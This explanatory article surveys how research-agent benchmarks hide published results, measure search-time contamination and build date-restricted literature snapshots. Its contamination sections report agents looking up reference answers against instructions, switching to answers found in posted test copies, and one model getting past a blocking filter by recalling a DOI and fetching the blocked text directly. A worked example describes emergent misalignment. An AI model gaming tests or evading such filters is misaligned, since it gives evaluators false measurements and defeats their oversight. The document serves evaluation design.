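# Frozen literature snapshots and date-restricted search for research agents

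## Why research tests need the literature and how open search gives away answers

A research agent is an AI model that carries out a research task over many steps, using tools such as search and code. It may read papers, download data, run experiments and write up a conclusion. Its performance is hard to measure because a new finding has no answer key, and confirming one can take laboratory work or a large human study. Evaluators therefore mostly take a published result, hide it, and ask the agent to reach it. The publication that supplies the task and the reference answer is called the source paper.

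*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes one such task, built from *Lost in the Middle*, a paper on how language models use long inputs. The agent receives the question of how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in the input. It does not receive the experimental design or the paper's conclusion that accuracy is highest when the relevant document comes first or last and lowest when it is in the middle. The agent has to design an experiment, run it and state what it found. A language model then splits that statement into single claims and checks them against the paper's claims.

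Other tests hide a different part of the source paper. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) keeps a paper's datasets, scoring code and comparison methods, and removes only the new method the paper proposed. *PACE* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hides the proofs of 51 theorems from 24 applied mathematics papers and grades each attempted proof against a hidden list of steps. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) starts from Cochrane reviews, which pool the medical studies on a clinical question. It turns each review's stated objective into the question and uses the review authors' conclusions as the reference answer.

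In all of these designs, the agent needs earlier work to do the task properly, but that work is on the same web as the source paper.

### What an agent needs earlier work for

Agents need the literature partly for definitions. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) asks agents to re-derive findings from public health data, and it keeps a search tool in the test because agents need variable definitions, codebooks and the conventions of earlier studies. In one failure case, the source paper put the median administrative share of costs at non-profit US hospitals at 17.9%. The agent answered 20.42% because it used a column of costs before adjustment. It had also computed 17.40% from another column, but reported that figure only as a side check. To choose the right column, the agent had to know which one people in the field mean by "costs", and that information is in earlier papers.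 The agent had a search tool in this case, however, and still chose the wrong column.

Agents also need known methods. In mathematics, a proof can use an existing theorem only if the theorem's conditions hold in the new setting, so the prover needs the exact statement. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives a rough measure of this need in machine learning. Its agents look for training methods that correct faults in small language models, such as sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's stated belief. Each run starts with a literature review that all the agents can read. With the review, the best method closed 29.4% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20.7% without it. Removing internet access caused no detectable loss. Each condition was run only once, so the results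 are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that agents need the contents of the literature more than a live connection to it.

A new method also has to beat existing ones, called baselines. Garikaparthi and colleagues use baselines as the lower bound of their scale and the source paper's own result as a soft upper bound. An agent running on GPT-5 improved on the baselines in only one of 15 runs. The evaluators gave the agent the baselines, but in open-ended work the researcher has to find them, along with whatever else others have already tried, to know whether a result is new.

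Removing search altogether would stop an agent from finding the source paper, but it would also remove all of this. The agent would have only what it retained from training, a limit no working scientist faces, and a failure could mean either poor reasoning or just a missing codebook.

One way to keep open search from giving away answers is to use unpublished source papers, whose answers aren't online. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and the open web, and had the papers' authors grade the results. Both submissions earned clear rejections, partly because the agents engaged only shallowly with the literature, so access to the open web does not guarantee that an agent will read well. The method needs willing authors and days of expert grading per paper, which is why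 the study covers only two papers.

### How open search exposes the answer

If the source paper is published and the search tool is unrestricted, the agent can use answer lookup, which means finding the reference answer in a document instead of deriving it. The research question makes an excellent search query because the evaluator wrote it from the paper.

Telling an agent not to look up the answer is a weak defence. Jung and colleagues observed agents fetching the conclusion of the very review under test despite being told not to, and every system they tested scored lower once a filter blocked such pages. Wang, Bai and colleagues also left web access open, but they inspected the records of their runs and found that the agents followed instructions. The tasks may explain the difference. Wang, Bai and colleagues had coding agents run experiments, whereas Jung and colleagues had agents summarise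 medical evidence, which consists largely of searching for material, and the most useful result they could find was the finished summary.

Leakage is the general term for an agent receiving the answer or other information it should not yet have. Leakage that happens while the agent searches, rather than during the model's training, is search-time contamination. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) introduced that term for a narrower case, in which a search returns material derived from the test itself.

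They ran three search agents from Perplexity on three question sets: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with 2,500 expert-written questions; SimpleQA, with 4,326 short factual questions; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They logged every page the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if any page's address contained both "huggingface" and the name of the test. Hugging Face is a site where researchers share datasets, and third parties had posted open copies of the tests there with the answers. The contamination rate was about 3.4% on HLE for all three agents, around 1% on SimpleQA, and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA. In one logged case, an agent worked out its own wrong answer, found the official one in a posted copy, and switched to it.

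Han and colleagues checked whether the contaminated questions might just be easier by blocking Hugging Face and running the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 points, which is good evidence that the copies had raised accuracy. The effect on the whole test is small, because 15 points on 3.4% of the questions moves the total HLE score by roughly half a point. They argue that the 3% matters because leading models often have similar scores, but the gap in their example is 2.2 points, which half a point would not close.

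The count misses every copy on another site, and it can include unrelated pages because "hle" is short enough to appear in their addresses. It also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

A further comparison suggests that one site was only part of the problem. Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each test's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA stayed well above those with no search but fell below those with open search, most visibly for the strongest agent on HLE. Pages from after the release were therefore helping, but the comparison cannot show whether they provided answers or just useful later reading. The date filter also let some later pages through.

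### Three levels of exposure

A web address is a crude signal of contamination, since a page can mention a test without revealing any of it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates three levels of contamination and detects each with a different method.

Benchmark metadata leakage means that the search results include URLs tied to the test or to sites that host such material. The researchers found these by matching URLs against a list of patterns. Question-context leakage means that a page contains the question's wording, or the passage it was based on, but not the answer. The researchers measured this by the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, relative to the question's length. Explicit answer leakage means that a page contains both the question and its answer. A language model judged these cases and was told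 to reject pages that had only a similar question. On a hand-labelled sample of questions, it caught 83.3% of the real cases and had no false positives.

Their main experiment ran Tongyi Deep Research, an openly available search agent, on 6,803 medical and scientific questions from six tests.

| Test | Questions | Answer found on a retrieved page | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
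|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 89.00% | 91.28% |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 91.96% | 94.86% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 72.47% | 87.34% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 28.45% | 40.61% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 15.44% | 24.83% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 73.15% | 76.17% |

Exposure varies widely and is highest for MedMCQA, an older set of Indian medical entrance questions that exam-preparation sites have copied repeatedly. When the agent found an explicit answer, it used it. On MedQA, the share of correct provisional answers rose from 7.7% just before such a find to 89.7% just after. The two milder levels did not reliably have this effect, and provisional accuracy on MedQA fell after a metadata hit.

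Wang, Zhang and colleagues put the resulting inflation at up to 4% on the HLE questions. The figure appears to be the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.83%) and on the 77 that showed no leakage of any kind (20.78%). This comparison is weak evidence because the two groups contain different questions, which may differ in difficulty. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the same comparison shows higher accuracy where there was no metadata leakage. The address patterns include common words such as "test", so a page about a blood test could match. The judge found explicit answers for only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two points. The table also shows that search raised accuracy on MedXpertQA by 12 points, although answers surfaced for fewer than 1% of questions. Most of that gain must have come from something other than the leaks the judge detected.

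Both studies used exam-style questions, which leak only if somebody has posted a copy of the test. A research test is more exposed because its answer appears in the source paper and in every abstract, news story and later article that repeats the finding, even if nobody has posted the test. Restricting the agent to scholarly sources does not help by itself. Valyu, a commercial agent that draws on curated collections, showed no leakage on 100 MedQA questions. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues also gave it questions taken from abstracts in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, which Valyu can search. They found leakage in 65 of 100 questions according to their appendix, and in 78% according to their main text.

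### Retrieved answers and remembered answers

In the same study, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without. The leak made almost no difference because the model could already answer nearly every question.

An agent can give the reference answer without doing the research, either by retrieving a document that contains it or by reproducing it from the model's training data. (It can also guess well, as Li and colleagues found with many medical findings.) Limits on search address only retrieval. To guard against answers from training, evaluators choose source papers that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date up to which its developer says the training data runs. Search limits are still needed for these papers, because a paper too new for the training data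 may be the first result on the live web.

The routes can also combine. Jung and colleagues used a filter to keep the source review away from their agents. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got past it by recalling the review's DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give each article, and using it with the browsing tool to request the text directly from Europe PMC, a public database of biomedical papers. The researchers closed that gap once they saw it.

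### Three conditions of access

To separate these effects, evaluators can run the same task under different conditions. In a no-search run, the agent has no access to literature, so any success depends on the model's memory, its reasoning and the data provided in the task. In a dated-search run, it can find only documents that were public before a cutoff date, normally set to exclude the source paper. In an open-search run, it can search the live web without restriction. Miao and colleagues compare all three on their proof tasks. Their middle condition offers only the titles, abstracts and publication details of older papers.

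Comparing an agent's performance with no search and with date-restricted search estimates how much earlier work contributes. The further change when search is opened up estimates the contribution of later material. This second estimate combines the effect of looking up answers with the effect of newer methods and corrections that a researcher working today would be right to use.

Evaluators build the middle condition in three main ways. They can limit the agent to a literature snapshot, which is a fixed collection of stored papers. They can give it a date-restricted search tool, which searches live databases but returns only documents dated before the cutoff. Or they can have it search saved copies of web pages as they stood in the past.

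## Choosing the cutoff date

The date the answer first became public determines the cutoff, so an evaluator has to know it. To apply the cutoff, the evaluator also needs a date for every document the search tool might return.

Documents that state the answer can get past the cutoff if the evaluator dates the answer too late or dates those documents too early. When dates are uncertain, it is safer to use the earliest plausible date for the answer and the latest plausible date for each document. This excludes some documents the agent could legitimately have read, but it does not reveal the answer.

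### The rule in ResearchProofBench

Miao and colleagues give an exact version of the rule for ResearchProofBench, their set of proof tasks. Its searchable documents all come from arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers, often long before a journal publishes them. A paper posted this way is a preprint. Authors can replace a preprint with a revised version, and arXiv keeps the old ones. For a task t, the agent may see these documents:

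allowed(t) = { d : public(d) < κ(p(t)) }

Here d is a single version of an arXiv paper and public(d) is its release date. A version is excluded unless the evaluators have verified that date. The source paper of task t is p(t), and κ is its cutoff, so all tasks from one paper share a cutoff. The cutoff is the date the answer first became public, according to the evaluators' records, or an earlier date chosen to be safe.

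The "less than" sign excludes a document released exactly at the cutoff. Many records give a day without a time, and Miao and colleagues read such a cutoff as 00:00 UTC, the start of the day. That reading excludes everything released on that day, including the answer.

For each paper, the search tool returns the latest version from before the cutoff. Suppose a paper appeared in January, with revisions in March and September, and the cutoff is in June. The agent gets the March title and abstract. The September abstract might describe results that nobody had in June, but rejecting the paper because its current version is too new would remove knowledge that was available at the time. If the tool finds no version from before the cutoff, it returns nothing rather than the current version.

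Revisions of the source paper do not move the cutoff, even if evaluators prefer to grade against a corrected proof from a later version. The first version had already made the answer public, and the agent could read that version if the cutoff moved to the date of the correction.

A date rule cannot detect an older paper that proves the same theorem, or an early appearance of the answer that is missing from the evaluators' records. Miao and colleagues partly address this by recording whether the returned text gave the agent a definition, a usable result, a method it still had to work out, or the requested answer.

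### Why documents are hard to date

The most visible date on an arXiv paper is its date stamp, which records when the author completed the submission, according to the site's *Submission Guidelines*. The paper becomes public later, when arXiv announces it. Under the schedule in *Availability of submissions*, a paper submitted just after 14:00 on a Friday, US Eastern time, appears at 20:00 on Monday, and moderation can delay it further. Revised versions follow the same schedule.

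Using the date stamp for the source paper is harmless, since it puts the cutoff a few days early. Using it for the documents in the collection is unsafe, because a paper stamped before the cutoff may have become public after it. The gap is usually small, but a follow-up or competing paper can appear within days of the original. The month in an arXiv identifier is always the month of first announcement, so it is more reliable than the stamp in that respect, but it doesn't give the day.

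A journal article may appear as a preprint, then on the journal's website, then in a print issue, each with its own date. Li and colleagues dated each candidate for BioStudyBench by the earliest of these dates and dropped 95 candidates that had earlier preprints. A paper published in a journal in July could already be in a model's training data if its preprint came out in March.

A simple date query can return papers that went online before the date range begins. According to the National Library of Medicine's *PubMed Tutorial*, a date-range search matches both electronic and print publication dates. A search for articles from July onwards would therefore also return one that went online in May and reached print in July.

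Some records give only a year, and databases often fill in 1 January. Li and colleagues found this problem in their own sources, so they re-checked the dates of returned records. The default makes almost every document look older than it is, by ten months for a November paper, and can therefore let in papers published after the cutoff. An evaluator who has only the year could date the paper 31 December or leave it out, as the ResearchProofBench rule requires for any unverified date.

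A filled-in date can also hide legitimate papers. In 2001, PubMed's staff found about 4,000 records without an entry date and dated them all 7 February 2001, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *Small Number of PubMed Citations Receive New Entrez Date* (2001). A search limited to entry dates up to the end of 1999, for example, would miss any of these papers that were already in PubMed by then. These omissions make the task harder than it should be, and a check for leaks will not find them.

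Talks and code are harder still, because authors often present a result at a seminar or put their code online before the paper has a formal record. The indexes that evaluators use to date papers do not cover slides or code repositories, and a repository can contain the result even if its description does not mention it. An evaluator can search for these by hand but will not find them all. This is a good reason to allow an earlier cutoff, although each month of safety margin also removes a month of real prior work.

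### One cutoff per task or one for the whole test

ResearchProofBench and BioStudyBench set a separate cutoff for each source paper, so the agent can use nearly everything that the paper's authors could have read before they published. The search tool must then apply the current task's cutoff, and runs must not share notes. If they did, an agent could read one task's source paper while working on a task with a later cutoff, then use its notes when it reached the task with the earlier cutoff. Miao and colleagues start every task with an empty workspace.

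Using the same cutoff for every task is simpler, because there is only one collection to store and one date to audit. But to be safe, the cutoff must precede the earliest answer to any of the tasks. The source papers in BioStudyBench appeared between July and September 2026, so a common cutoff would have to fall at the start of July, and a task from a late September paper would lose almost three months of literature. That loss is probably tolerable in most fields, but if the source papers spanned several years, the later tasks would lose the methods they build on.

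A test's release date can serve as a common cutoff only if the answers first became public with the test. Han and colleagues used this cutoff for their exam-style questions, because nobody could have posted a copy of the test before it existed. For a test built from published papers, the release date is always too late, because the source papers came out first.

### Freezing the evidence before the outcome

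A shared cutoff date suits forecasting tasks better. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to make research decisions as of a past date and grades them by what the field did next. It has 500 tasks in four areas of AI research. An agent may have to choose which of several research directions will gain momentum, identify the main bottleneck in an area, rank options for a team's next project, or choose a suitable conference for a piece of work.

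For a question q and cutoff t, Tian and colleagues write K≤t(q) for the papers the agent may use and G>t(q) for the hidden targets, which they derive largely from later papers. They collected papers through March 2026 and set two main cutoffs: 30 September 2025 for 306 tasks, six months before the collection ends, and 31 December 2025 for 69 tasks, three months before. The other 125 tasks are about choosing a conference, and their cutoffs follow the conference's schedule. The agents cannot search the web and use only stored collections totaling 6,580 documents.

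This cutoff is inclusive, so the agent can access papers dated on the cutoff day. In ResearchProofBench, those papers could contain the answer. Here the extra day matters little because the outcome is a trend over months, which no single paper contains.

Forecasting questions are written after the outcome, so a question or its list of options may leak later information by using a term that became common only afterwards. Human reviewers checked each ForeSci task for this kind of leak. A collection of papers gathered in March 2026 and then cut at September 2025 by first posting date will also contain text from later revisions, unless the builders retrieve the older versions.

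The outcome must also be absent from the models' training data, so Tian and colleagues used only models with knowledge cutoffs before 30 September 2025. They searched 5,000 answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 for named papers, methods, models, datasets and systems that first became public after the task's cutoff. They dated each item by its first arXiv version if it had one, and otherwise by its official release or first appearance on a publisher's site.

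The search produced 117 candidate mentions, and manual review confirmed none as leaks. This is good evidence that agents rarely cite later work openly, with an upper bound of 0.08% of answers. It is much weaker evidence against subtler leakage. Reviewers did not count a method as a leak if the agent proposed it as something to develop, and the audit did not cover general ideas. It would have missed a forecast based on a model's vague memory of a later trend.

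### A worked example: emergent misalignment

A finding by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) would make a good test question. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The resulting model gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice or claims that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. They call this emergent misalignment. An evaluator could ask an agent how training on insecure code affects a model's behaviour outside coding, and let it run the experiment.

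The finding has several possible dates. Betley and colleagues released the first preprint in February 2025. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), held that July, published a version in its proceedings. *Nature* published the extended article online on 14 January 2026 and in the print issue dated 15 January.

By January 2026 other researchers had written a good deal about the effect. The *Nature* article cites six follow-up preprints, of which four date from June 2025, one from July and one from August, according to their identifiers. Some reproduce the effect with bad medical or risky financial advice instead of insecure code, and others look for its cause inside the model. An archived copy of the original project's code also dates from 2025. On 12 November 2025 a seminar at Imperial College London included a talk by Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), *Emergent Misalignment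 is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. The original finding appears in the slides under the heading "Narrow Finetuning Leads to General Misalignment".

The table compares five cutoff dates under the strict rule, which requires a document to be older than the cutoff. Each row lists only what its date adds to the rows above.

| Cutoff | Reason for choosing it | Material on the finding that it adds |
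|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2025 | Start of the month of the first preprint | None |
| 1 July 2025 | Start of the month of the ICML conference | The first preprint and the four follow-ups from June |
| 14 January 2026 | Online publication in *Nature* | The ICML paper, the follow-ups from July and August, and the talk by Soligo and colleagues |
| 15 January 2026 | Print publication in *Nature* | The *Nature* article itself |
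| 1 December 2026 | A recent date shared by many tasks | Later papers that apply, restate or dispute the finding |

Only the first choice leaves the agent with something to discover. If an evaluator took the *Nature* article as the source and used its online publication date as the cutoff, the article would be excluded, but the agent could still read eleven months of other people's accounts of it.

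The early cutoff still leaves the agent with what it needs for the experiment. Betley and colleagues adapted their coding tasks from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper on hidden triggers in language models. They compared their models with ones trained to comply with harmful requests, a method also published by 2024. Two of their behavioural tests date from 2022 and 2023.

Even this cutoff could fail if a paper's date gives only the year. The *Nature* article's reference to the ICML paper gives only the year, 2025. If a database turned that into 1 January 2025, the paper would appear older than its own preprint and would pass a cutoff of 1 February. Something similar could happen with a cutoff of 14 January, the *Nature* date. The conference record of *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, the follow-up by Soligo and colleagues, gives only the year 2026. If a database read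 that as 1 January, the paper would pass the cutoff no matter when in the year it came out.

An evaluator can also misdate the answer by relying on citations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) cites "Betley et al. (2026)" for the finding, which is the right year for the journal article but about a year late for the finding itself. An evaluator who dated the finding from that citation would include the preprint and most of the follow-ups in the snapshot.

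A blocklist, a list of items the search tool must never return, would not fix the problem of a late cutoff. It can block the preprint, the ICML paper and the *Nature* article because their titles and identifiers are known, but it would miss *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a paper on another subject that summarizes the finding in one sentence while explaining one of its own experiments.

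The latest cutoff in the table also lets in papers that disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), from July, reproduces the effect but finds it much more fragile than earlier work had implied. In its experiments, a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. Much of this apparent cure depended on the length of the answers in the training data, and once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could be made misaligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), from November, describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, and treats its cause as an open question. An agent that read both might give a more careful answer than the original paper did, and lose marks because the grader compares its answer with the original claims.

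The right cutoff also depends on which result the evaluator takes from the paper. The *Nature* article reports misaligned answers in about 50% of cases for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, so the February preprint cannot contain that figure. The article also adds experiments on how the misbehaviour develops during training. For a task built on one of these later results, a cutoff of 1 February 2025 would be safe but needlessly strict, because it would hide the original discovery on which the later work built. The evaluator should find out when that particular result first became public and set the cutoff at that date, so that the agent can read the preprint as earlier work.

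No search cutoff would make the original finding new to a current model. The eight models Li and colleagues tested have knowledge cutoffs between September 2025 and June 2026, so each model's training data extends at least seven months past the first preprint.

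## Frozen collections of papers

A literature snapshot gives the evaluator the most control over what an agent can read. Every agent searches the same stored files, and the evaluator can check them for the answer in advance.

The search tool has to return only documents from the collection. In *HybridResearcher* (2026), a search returns five documents, each with an identifier and a web address. A second tool takes the identifier and returns the stored text without opening the address, so the agent cannot reach a newer version of the page.

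### Building the collection

The builder of a frozen collection first decides which records to harvest. *RINI* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how language models describe the novelty of their own research proposals. Its collection holds 50,938 arXiv records from 2018 to 2023 in computational linguistics, machine learning and computer vision. Each year from 2019 to 2023 contributes about 8,330 papers, even though these fields grew quickly, so the collection is probably a sample with a yearly quota. Someone may therefore have published an idea even if a search of the collection doesn't find it.

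The next step is to remove duplicates. Du and colleagues compared normalized titles, kept the record with the lowest identifier in each set of duplicates, and dropped six records, which left 50,932. A duplicated paper takes up two places in search results. It can also cause a leak if its copies carry different dates, because a date filter could exclude one and return the other. Title matching misses some duplicates, since authors sometimes rename a paper between versions.

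Each remaining paper needs a version and the date that version became public, so the evaluator can apply the admission rule for a task's cutoff. When Du and colleagues use a paper as evidence that an idea already existed, they record the exact version and passage.

The builder then chooses between abstracts and full text. Abstracts are easy to obtain, but full text nearly always has gaps. Du and colleagues stored titles and abstracts for the whole collection. They tried to fetch full text for only 3,024 papers and obtained usable text for 2,797. Most failures were missing files or conversions that came out too short. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), which tests a small model that runs on a personal computer, has full text for 656 of 1,062 documents.

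How much an agent loses by reading only abstracts depends on the task. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues) tested agents on hard-to-find facts and at first showed them only the first 512 tokens of each document, or a few hundred words. Letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%. *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had agents look for earlier papers that could advance a research project. In a test on 100 questions, letting the agent read beyond the abstract changed the share of the right papers it found by at most four percentage points. An abstract usually contains a paper's main idea, but a particular fact can be anywhere in the text. Storing only abstracts therefore does not prevent answer lookup, because a source paper's main result is normally in its abstract.

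Once the text is final, the builder indexes it for search and publishes a manifest, which lists every stored file with its size, date and hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different one. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* has a single hash for the entire snapshot. Its public release leaves out the article text but includes a list of papers and a script that rebuilds the collection from arXiv and an existing dataset. Another laboratory can run the script and compare hashes. If an author has revised a paper since then, the hashes will differ, but the old text cannot be recovered from them. A builder who is not allowed to share the text should therefore also list version numbers.

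### How the search tool ranks papers

The retriever is the part of the tool that picks and ranks documents for a query. An agent usually sees only the first five or ten results, so it will usually miss a paper ranked fortieth.

BM25, a formula from the 1990s, ranks documents by the query words they contain:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(w) × f(w, d) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(w, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / avg)]

The sum runs over the words w in the query q. The term f(w, d) is the number of times w occurs in document d, |d| is the document's length, and avg is the average document length in the collection. IDF(w), the inverse document frequency, is larger when fewer documents contain w, so a match on "sycophancy" adds much more to the score than a match on "model". The constant k₁ controls how quickly repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and b controls how strongly the formula penalizes long documents.

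Embedding search can find papers that BM25 misses because they express the same idea in other words. A neural network turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The tool returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. It could match a query about "giving in to the user" to a paper on sycophancy. Embedding search is less reliable than BM25 for exact names and numbers, and the network can process text only up to a maximum length.

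Many search tools combine the two. Their scores are on different scales, so adding them would make little sense. Reciprocal-rank fusion uses only each document's position in each list:

RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (k + rankᵢ(d))

The sum runs over the lists i, and a list without the document adds nothing. Kim and colleagues set k to 60 when merging results from several versions of a query. Du and colleagues use fusion to combine BM25 with SPECTER2, an embedding model for scientific papers. With k = 60, three papers might score as follows.

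| Paper | BM25 rank | Embedding rank | Calculation | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30 | 1/61 + 1/90 | 0.0275 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 1/64 + 1/65 | 0.0310 |
| C | Not in the list | 2 | 1/62 | 0.0161 |

Paper B comes first, although it tops neither list, because both retrievers rank it fairly high and a large k gives more weight to agreement between the lists. With k = 0, paper A would score 1.03 to paper B's 0.45, because first place in one list would add a full point.

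### A broad slice of a field

Du and colleagues chose their 50,932 papers by subject and year, not because the papers held answers to particular questions. Such a collection can serve many tasks, but it may lack a paper that a task needs.

For each research topic, Du and colleagues selected a paper that had already established the central idea. They gave models an excerpt from either that paper or another paper on the same topic, then compared the proposals the models wrote. Supplying the paper that established the idea did not clearly reduce unsupported claims of novelty. Human annotators examined 175 proposals written with an excerpt from that paper. The model identified the paper as relevant in 137 of them but correctly credited it with the idea in only 61. An agent can still misuse earlier work that a good snapshot makes available, as the agent that picked the wrong hospital cost column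 did.

Kim and colleagues also start from a broad slice, but they use a different cutoff date for each question. They had 184 researchers check descriptions of the open questions behind 207 of their own recent computer science papers, as those questions stood before the papers' main findings. The researchers also marked which earlier papers had helped or could have helped. An agent receives one of the resulting 894 questions and has to find the marked papers. The collection of 190,896 papers consists of about 181,000 from arXiv, dated 2020 to 2024, plus the papers that the 207 source papers cite. For each question, the tool hides papers published after the source paper, leaving a median of 190,574.

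The date cut removes only about 320 papers for a typical question, because the source papers are all from 2025 or 2026 and the harvest had already left out nearly everything that recent. This keeps later work out, but it also leaves the collection thin for the months just before each source paper. The only papers from 2025 onwards are ones that some source paper cited, so a late date hints that a paper was relevant to one of the source papers. There are few such papers, so the hint probably doesn't help much. The cutoff is the source paper's publication date rather than the start of the project, so the agent can also find papers that the researchers did not have when they began.

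Kim and colleagues measured recall, the share of marked papers that appeared among the first 20 results. The best embedding retriever reached 48% when it received the question as written. The best search agent under their main rules, running on GPT-4.1, reached 42%. The agent searched with a different embedding model, Gemini Embedding 2, although the abstract describes it as using the same retriever. On its own, Gemini Embedding 2 reaches about 44%, averaged across the two types of question. The agent's extra searches therefore lowered recall by about two points, not six.

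The main rules also excluded recent models, to make sure that no model had seen the source papers in training. Kim and colleagues therefore used GPT-4.1 and o3, whose knowledge cutoffs are in June 2024. An agent running on the more recent Claude Fable 5.1, with a cutoff of June 2026, reached 51%. It beat the best retriever by 53% to 39% on questions about a project's central problem, but scored 50% to the best retriever's 51% on questions about one subfield.

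Fable 5.1 may have done better on the central questions because it remembered the source papers. Another recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, led the retriever by seven points on papers from before its knowledge cutoff and by six points on papers from after it, which suggests that memory is not the main reason. Each group had only 23 papers, so this comparison would miss a modest effect of memory.

Agents mostly failed because they never saw the right papers. About half of the papers researchers marked appeared in none of an agent's searches. Of the marked papers an agent did see, about two-thirds came from its first search, which used the question as written. Rewording the question rarely helped, because the papers researchers rejected were at least as similar to the question as the ones they marked.

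Kim and colleagues also tested how much a leak from the source paper would raise recall, using an agent on Gemini 3.7 Flash. On 46 central questions, recall was 39% with the collection alone, 50% when the agent also had the source paper's title and abstract, and 74% when it had the bibliography. With web search added, recall was 38%. The source paper appeared in the web results for 85 of the 203 questions in the full comparison, but search results do not show the reference list, which the agent would have needed to benefit.

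### Collections assembled around the questions

BrowseComp-Plus starts from the questions in its parent, BrowseComp. These 1,266 questions have short answers that are deliberately hard to find on the web. One question describes a publication only by its approximate date, three of its themes and details about two of its authors.

Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer, and had it search for pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then checked the pages, marked the passages that justified each clue, and looked for replacements where the evidence was insufficient. This took more than 400 hours, and 830 questions remained. The students also labelled the documents that contain the answer itself.

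Chen and colleagues added hard negatives to this set. These are documents that look relevant but do not answer the question. To find them, they used GPT-4o to split each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for each of these, and stored up to 100 results per search. The final collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 supporting documents and 76 negatives per question.

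*SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to scientific papers. Its short questions ask the agent to identify a paper from details such as its year and number of authors, a result in one of its figures, and the references it shares with another named paper. For each of four domains, the collection starts with the target papers, the paper that shares the most references with each target, and the references of both. Hu and colleagues then add papers published since 2020 in major conferences and journals until the domain has about 50,000 papers, or about 40,000 in the humanities.

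A collection of this kind is sure to contain the documents the agent needs, because the builder put them there. This lets the evaluator tell search failures from reasoning failures. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of questions correctly when Chen and colleagues gave it all the supporting documents, but 14.6% when it had to find them with BM25. Nearly all of its errors with BM25 therefore came from not finding the documents.

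### How much the retriever matters

With the documents fixed, Chen and colleagues could change the retriever and leave everything else alone. The table gives the accuracy of seven models.

| Model | No search | BM25 | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
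| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.4% |

The models are more than a year old, so the accuracy levels are out of date, but the effect of the retriever is large throughout. The three strongest models gained 14 points each, and the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Opus 4 more than doubled. The change can even reverse a ranking. gpt-oss-120B beats GPT-4.1 whenever both use the same retriever, but GPT-4.1 with embedding search beats gpt-oss-120B with BM25. When research agents bring their own search tools, differences in their scores therefore reflect those tools as well as research ability.

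The column without search shows that GPT-5 answered a quarter of these obscure questions from memory, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the questions were in its training data. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) also warns that BrowseComp's questions and answers are spreading through papers, leaderboards and logs. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a direct test in which researchers remove every supporting document from the BrowseComp-Plus index and leave only the distractors, so an agent that still answers correctly must have remembered the answer or guessed.

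BM25 can outperform embedding search. Hu and colleagues tested DR Tulu, an open research agent, with three retrievers on their short questions. With ten results per search, it scored 81.2% with BM25, and 63.0% and 49.3% with two embedding models. They suggest several reasons why their result differs from that on BrowseComp-Plus. Their documents are about twice as long and the evidence is more scattered, whereas in BrowseComp-Plus the answer often appears near the start of a document. DR Tulu also tends to search with strings of keywords, which suit BM25.

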